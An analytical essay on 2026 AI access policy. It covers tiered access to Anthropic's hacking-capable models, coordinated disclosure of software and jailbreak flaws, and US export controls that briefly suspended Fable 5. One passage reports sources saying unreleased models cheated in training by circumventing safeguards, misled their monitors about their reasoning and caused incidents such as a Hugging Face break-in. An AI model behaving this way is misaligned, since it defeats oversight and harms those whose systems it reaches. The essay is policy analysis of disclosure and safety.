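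Glasswing's first members were among the richest technology companies in the world. A good argument for choosing them was that repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. They could also start at once, with staff able to check what the model found. But they were the defenders who needed help least. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in 500 of that number.

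The October rules let in many more people, though they still favour established organisations. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two testers with certificates in attack techniques, publishes information about its services and has evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to tell a real firm from a criminal's front, but they will also turn away some talented newcomers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but said that heavy demand was delaying Red Team decisions.

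The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't. But an electricity company outside the US that wants to test its grid with this level of access depends on a review involving another country's government, which may have its own reasons to hesitate. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who can currently reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

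People can benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but gave them no way to ask the model for an attack. It also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products.

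This is probably the best option for a hospital with two IT staff, which needs repaired software more than a hacking model. It is not completely safe, because a list of flaws would also help an attacker who passed off someone else's code as their own. It also does little for researchers with questions the product wasn't designed to answer.

### Models that never leave the company

The strictest form of access control is to let only the developer's own staff use a model. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, and found it noticeably better at many tasks, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models that it trains without intending to release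 them. A developer may therefore keep a model internal without having judged it too dangerous to release.

By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their newest models were too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that the companies were struggling to make the new models safe enough. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought the problems could be fixed. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell from the article how common each view was.

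Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The reply is right, though it is also convenient for a company that makes its money by releasing models. Identity checks and screening protect mainly against bad users, and an internal model's users are staff the company already trusts. These measures don't address a model that misbehaves on its own. Mills's sources described models that cheated to score better in training, sometimes by getting around safeguards, and that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. Unreleased models had also caused real incidents,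 including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer's staff may give such a model access to the company's own code and computers, where it could do more damage than in a customer's chat window.

Internal use still keeps the model away from criminals and careless customers, so Anthropic's point is a reason for further precautions inside the company, not for release. Mills reports that some people would like the leading companies to keep the most advanced models and give outsiders products built on them. The public already benefits from some internal models this way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can study the proof without having the model.

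But this arrangement would leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could use or test. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice if they did. Customers complained about Fable 5's excessive refusals, and Anthropic changed the model within three months. If an internal model had a worse fault, only the company's own staff could complain.

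## Telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public

A model that finds flaws makes software safer only if someone repairs them, and the finder often can't, because the code belongs to somebody else. Security researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that an American clearing house called CERT/CC has taken reports from finders and arranged repairs with software makers since 1988.

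### The procedure and its deadline

A researcher who finds a suspected flaw first reproduces it to check that it is real and judge how serious it is. The researcher then reports it privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for the software), with a suggested repair if possible. After the maintainer writes and releases a patch, the researcher publishes the details so that users know why they need the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

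If a patch is ready before the usual 90-day deadline, researchers customarily publish the flaw's details about 45 days after the patch's release, according to Anthropic. Trail of Bits, a security firm, waits 30 days after a patch under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, also waited 30 days. The wait gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read exactly what it repairs.

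Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave a flaw open indefinitely while users kept trusting the software and someone else perhaps found it too. But a deadline can run out before the repair is ready. In 2015 Google published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched, and Microsoft accused it of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Such cases later became rare. Around the start of 2020, Project Zero said that maintainers fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. Maintainers could therefore meet the deadline when reports arrived at the pace of human researchers, though the figure doesn't prove that the deadline caused the repairs.

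### What happened when a model did the finding

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, tested the procedure at a much faster pace. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Its May 2026 figures for serious flaws in those projects show where a backlog formed.

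| Stage | Serious flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the estimate |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 | Not a subset of those checked |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. Some maintainers asked for findings before they were checked, and 175 of the 530 reported flaws reached them that way, with only the model's assessment that they were serious. The other 355 or so were checked before being reported. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

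The model was right often enough to be very useful, though it overrated the severity of many real flaws. If the 62% also holds for the unchecked flaws, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious ones, about 50 for every one that a maintainer had patched.

Repair was slow because it still depended on people. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so a volunteer who handled one at a time would finish six in 90 days, and the model could find far more than that in a large project. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also offered two less worrying explanations, that most of the 90-day period was still to come and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But businesses that used Anthropic's public models to scan their own code didn't have to wait for a private report to reach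 a busy volunteer, and they patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (12%), though many reports were recent. These figures cover flaws of every severity and include findings from other Claude models, so they aren't directly comparable with those from May. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports, so getting their attention was no longer the main difficulty. Anthropic had sent 63% of the reports without an outside check, which saves time but passes the false alarms on to maintainers. The patches also protect only the users who install them. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough, and offered open-source projects free regular scans along with proposed patches.

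Anthropic publishes a ledger that lets outsiders follow this work without learning what the flaws are. For each flaw, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Project Zero began a simpler experiment in July 2025. Within about a week of each report, it announces which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is (Willis, 2025).

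In June, the security company VulnCheck used Anthropic's ledger to point out that ten findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being published. But the ledger is an incomplete safeguard, because Anthropic decides what to enter in it.

### The end of the 90-day custom

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that from February 2027, Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028, it will shorten this to 30 days. It will publish whether or not the maintainer has released a patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets the limit at 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027.

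Both changes are a response to AI getting better at finding flaws. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Attackers can also use AI to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed. Silvanovich thinks they can now do this almost immediately, so Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait after a patch. Anthropic will still wait before publishing full technical details, but is shortening the wait from 45 days to 30.

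They also disagree about minor flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because attackers are just as likely to discover a minor flaw as a serious one. That is a good reason not to ignore minor flaws, but the expected harm also depends on how much damage a flaw could do. Anthropic's longer limit for minor flaws therefore seems sensible when a maintainer can't repair everything at once.

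Software companies told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could expose users to unrepaired flaws. It might also push maintainers to fix the flaw with the nearest deadline before a more serious one, or to give up on deadlines they considered impossible. In response, Project Zero decided to shorten its deadline gradually. Anthropic's reduction is more abrupt, but the company promises to suggest patches where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress to ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

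The case for shorter deadlines depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws, and neither announcement gives a figure. The case against is easier to quantify, since the volunteer who could repair six serious flaws in 90 days could repair only two in 30. Anthropic may have to choose between publishing many unpatched flaws and making many exceptions. It has been lenient so far. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

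A shorter deadline also does nothing about confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not reported, because the deadline is counted from when a maintainer receives the report. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates of known flaws, but many were waiting because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report them, and attackers could rediscover those flaws too.

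### A biological flaw and its repair

Coordinated disclosure can work outside the software industry if a few organisations can fix the flaw. Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that the software often missed. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

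The researchers treated this as a security flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and deploy a fix. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists staff from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the contributors, so some of the people who needed the warning helped write the fix. The team published its study in *Science* in October 2025, after the fix was widely in use.

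The researchers had tested software from four developers, which at first missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the repair, each version missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Better design tools may make further repairs necessary. The study did not test whether an attacker could have turned the sequences into working toxins.

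Publishing the full methods and data could have helped someone evade the remaining defences. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity specialists. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team published the paper but sorted the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they were. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the sensitive tiers. Applicants state their identity, employer and purpose, and an expert committee decides whether to approve them. Approved applicants sign agreements that include a duty of secrecy.

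The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the risk subsides and for handing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running, and believes *Science* was the first leading journal to endorse such a system. In the H5N1 dispute, *Science* eventually printed the methods. Tiered access lets other scientists check sensitive results without everyone seeing them, although applicants depend on the committee to judge them fairly.

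### Flaws in AI models

Outsiders also find flaws in AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks, which get a model past its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that people who found one usually emailed the developer, often without result, or posted it on social media. In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT and others proposed a disclosure system with a standard report form, rules for responsible testing, legal protection for testers, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected and track the repairs.

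Testers need protection because finding a jailbreak usually means asking a model for something its developer forbids. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But almost a year later, their terms of service still banned much of this research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A promise not to sue would help, but the company could still suspend a tester's account. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* calls for protection against both lawsuits and suspensions, but only for researchers who responsibly disclose what they find.

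A model flaw may also have no patch. Programmers can usually correct a software flaw by changing the code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training. The developer can train the model to refuse the trick or add a classifier to block it, but a reworded version may still work. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution. It relies instead on the feedback buttons and forms in its products.

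Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which supports Google's view that a complete fix is difficult. But that difficulty is a poor reason to turn away reports, because a partial repair still makes attacks harder and the developer can't attempt one without knowing about the jailbreak. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

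The same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares a single report from as few as six required answers and suggests who should receive it. When they released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to accept them.

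Secrecy agreements can prevent people who find a flaw from warning other developers whose models share it. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But both companies' reward programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons required a secrecy agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws it had already fixed. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with hacking is more open. Anyone can submit one without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

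Anthropic had already loosened a similar restriction in Project Glasswing. Members at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May the company let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

Some developers share flaws with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For example,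 a company can test its safeguards against a jailbreak that a rival reported. This limit matters because the members are competitors and might otherwise withhold information.

Frontier Model Forum members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements, but outsiders have little evidence to check that claim, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. The agreement also excludes important developers, including SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Forum plans to bring in other companies, but warns that members will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits.

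Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, similar to CERT/CC. It would judge how serious each jailbreak was, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for repairs. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms, but secrecy agreements would still cover the full prompts and harmful answers. This seems better suited to models than the software custom of eventually publishing everything. If a developer can't fully fix a weakness by the deadline, the public can still learn that it exists and how the developer responded, without learning how to exploit it.

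## Government control over which models are released

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. Then, over two weeks, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for a new model. Officials used export controls, which require a government licence before an item or technology reaches foreign persons or countries, and requests that companies were formally free to refuse.

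### From controlling weights to testing models

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended export controls to AI model weights. The rule did not cover developers that kept the weights in the United States and let foreigners query the model.

The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department, which runs export controls on dual-use goods, announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

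The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach a year later. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

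Agencies also had to design a voluntary programme for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development was likely to be covered, and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer would together choose "trusted partners" to use the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The partners would get the model after the government's access period, so a developer that used all 30 days and then gave its partners early access would delay public release by more than a month.

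The NSA had a similar role in the 1980s, when cryptographers could send it their papers for comment. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on it, and may keep attackers from learning which abilities the NSA fears most. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Outside researchers also can't check whether the test measures real danger or whether officials treat every company alike.

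The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of testing instead. CAISI, a civilian office within the Commerce Department, already tests models under agreements with developers. It would be more open than an intelligence agency, although the NSA presumably knows more about what foreign hackers can do. The NSA could supply secret test material while CAISI runs a published procedure.

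A voluntary programme also misses any developer that doesn't join. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

The order explicitly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without a new law or an existing statute to rely on. The statement applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

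### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed hacking requests to a weaker model, and gave Mythos 5 to vetted users. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

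This was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. Just Security described the method as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. More time would have helped only partly. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users can easily disguise their location online, and that an American could pass the model's answers on to a foreigner.

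Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Administration officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

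Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that companies could hardly release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

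Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of an attack, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test.

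Judged by marginal risk, then, the Amazon report was a weak reason to withdraw the model. Officials may not have known that on 12 June. They had evidence that someone had got past the safeguards, and they could not be sure how much more the technique would let people do. That uncertainty would justify stopping access for a few days while specialists found out, but it is a weaker reason for a ban with no end date.

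Sources disagree about what happened before the letter. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic was dealing with several departments and White House offices, so different officials may have given it different answers.

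On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know whether the department had first asked for a voluntary pause, who had carried out the technical tests, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

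On that day, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the main concern is who the users are, because the government could choose which organisations used Mythos 5 but not which members of the public would use Fable 5.

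Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension probably improved security only slightly.

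The government did get lasting promises from Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks, tell officials about malicious activity, and work with them on standards for future releases. Anthropic also offered designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented a customer that sued over the suspension, but it is right that these criteria and protections are missing.

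The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

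By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A developer will be tempted to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, so the scale would be more useful to governments if someone else did the scoring.

### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence for an item already under export rules if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter makes two doubtful assumptions: that an AI model is a technology these rules cover, and that letting a foreigner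 use it over the internet is an export.

Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a controlled machine are an example. But Lutnick did not name any item that someone would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. The rules already cover some software for carrying out cyberattacks, so Lawfare suggests that a model's instructions for making or using that software might count as technology.

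That argument works better for particular answers than for a whole model, because most of a model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. A dangerous answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it.

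The department could in principle have avoided this problem by adding the models to its list of controlled items. But the entry that would have covered model weights came from the Biden administration's rule, and the Trump administration had given up its clearest legal route to controlling a model when it abandoned that rule.

The assumption about remote use conflicts with the department's earlier advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that a customer who uses software on a distant server, without receiving the code or other technology, has not received an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

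The old opinions don't fit AI perfectly, though. Accounting software on a remote server mostly rearranges the customer's own figures, while a model that is good at hacking may return a working attack program that the customer could not have written. If that program goes to a user abroad, it seems reasonable to call it an export, even though the model's weights never moved.

This would support restricting dangerous answers, or service to particular countries, more easily than it would support the ban Lutnick imposed. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains, an export can occur while the model and the user are both in America. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco would have needed a licence to ask Fable 5 to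 correct a spreadsheet. But the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, not Canada.

The House members also asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies or given public notice. The 2018 act requires both before the department identifies an emerging technology.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing. No judge ruled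 on either assumption, and the department can try the same method again.

Anthropic's choice to negotiate was understandable, because a lawsuit might have kept its best product off the market for months, while negotiation restored it in 18 days. But any company in that position has the same reason to settle, so the courts may never decide how far the government's power extends.

### OpenAI's limited preview

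OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

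Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, and that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

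There was some reason for caution, because the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive on one test of exploiting software flaws with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. OpenAI replied that its model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not complete one by itself.

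The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had just seen the government force a rival to withdraw its models, and it said cooperating was the best way to get GPT-5.6 to more people within weeks. This reasoning suggests OpenAI thought the government could delay the release whatever the law said.

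### A framework that few people have read

The administration met its August deadline for the voluntary programme. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework to selected technology companies but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Large companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and launches around them, which gives them an advantage over small competitors that have to guess what the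 rules are.

Leaving out open-source developers is also a mistake for safety reasons. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a check beforehand is most valuable for these models, and their developers most need to know how the check works.

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a loss, because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

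### Secret licensing or emergency power

Critics with different politics have described these steps as de facto licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together let the president decide which models the public gets and when, though no single step created a licence. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

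According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied in July that the government approves private companies' releases, but two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new models early. Under the executive order, officials and developers are supposed to choose early users together, so it matters whether a developer can say no. The government has remained involved in these choices by reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

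"Licensing" may be too generous a word. An ordinary licence has published requirements, and an applicant who meets them can expect to receive it and can usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic had no published requirements to meet in June.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which led some people to suspect that the export controls were a punishment. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials had a broader worry about hacking. Still, the government made only a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order and threatened prosecution.

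The case for an emergency power is that a government may have to act before it has all the facts. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the view that officials should stop foreigners from using a dangerous capability first and settle the technical argument afterwards, because they can restore access if they were wrong but can't undo an attack. A long public procedure would be useless if criminals were already using a jailbreak to break into hospitals.

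Many of the critics accept this. Conner thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets a fair and open process. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen after the first few days. Conner would require the government to disclose what it did, let the developer go to court, and perhaps allow Congress to overturn the decision.

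An expiry date would be a useful addition. If the June controls had lapsed after a week unless the Commerce Department gave a judge its evidence, officials would still have had time to test the jailbreak. They would also have had to address the finding that weaker models could do the same thing. The evidence could have stayed secret, because judges can examine classified material in private.

The government could keep the contents of the NSA's test secret and publish the procedure around it. Attackers would gain nothing useful from learning which office makes the decision, how long it has, or how a developer can appeal, but companies and the public need this information to judge whether the programme is fair.

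### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

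| Measure | What it covers | Use by foreigners over the internet | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 | Exports of model weights | Not covered | Binding on paper, but the government chose not to enforce it |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability, before release | No separate rule | Voluntary |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as an export | Binding until 30 June |
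| China's draft, October 2026 | 23 technologies, including deployment of restricted models overseas | Exempt | A proposal, with advance registration already required |

China published its list and described the exemptions, so companies can at least see which technologies the government has in mind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, although the list is still a draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

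The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, because a licence can't make public information secret again. The simplified licensing is harder to reconcile with preventing misuse, because a company can't control who uses a model once it publishes the weights. The draft looks better suited to keeping valuable technology in China while letting Chinese open models spread abroad than to preventing misuse.

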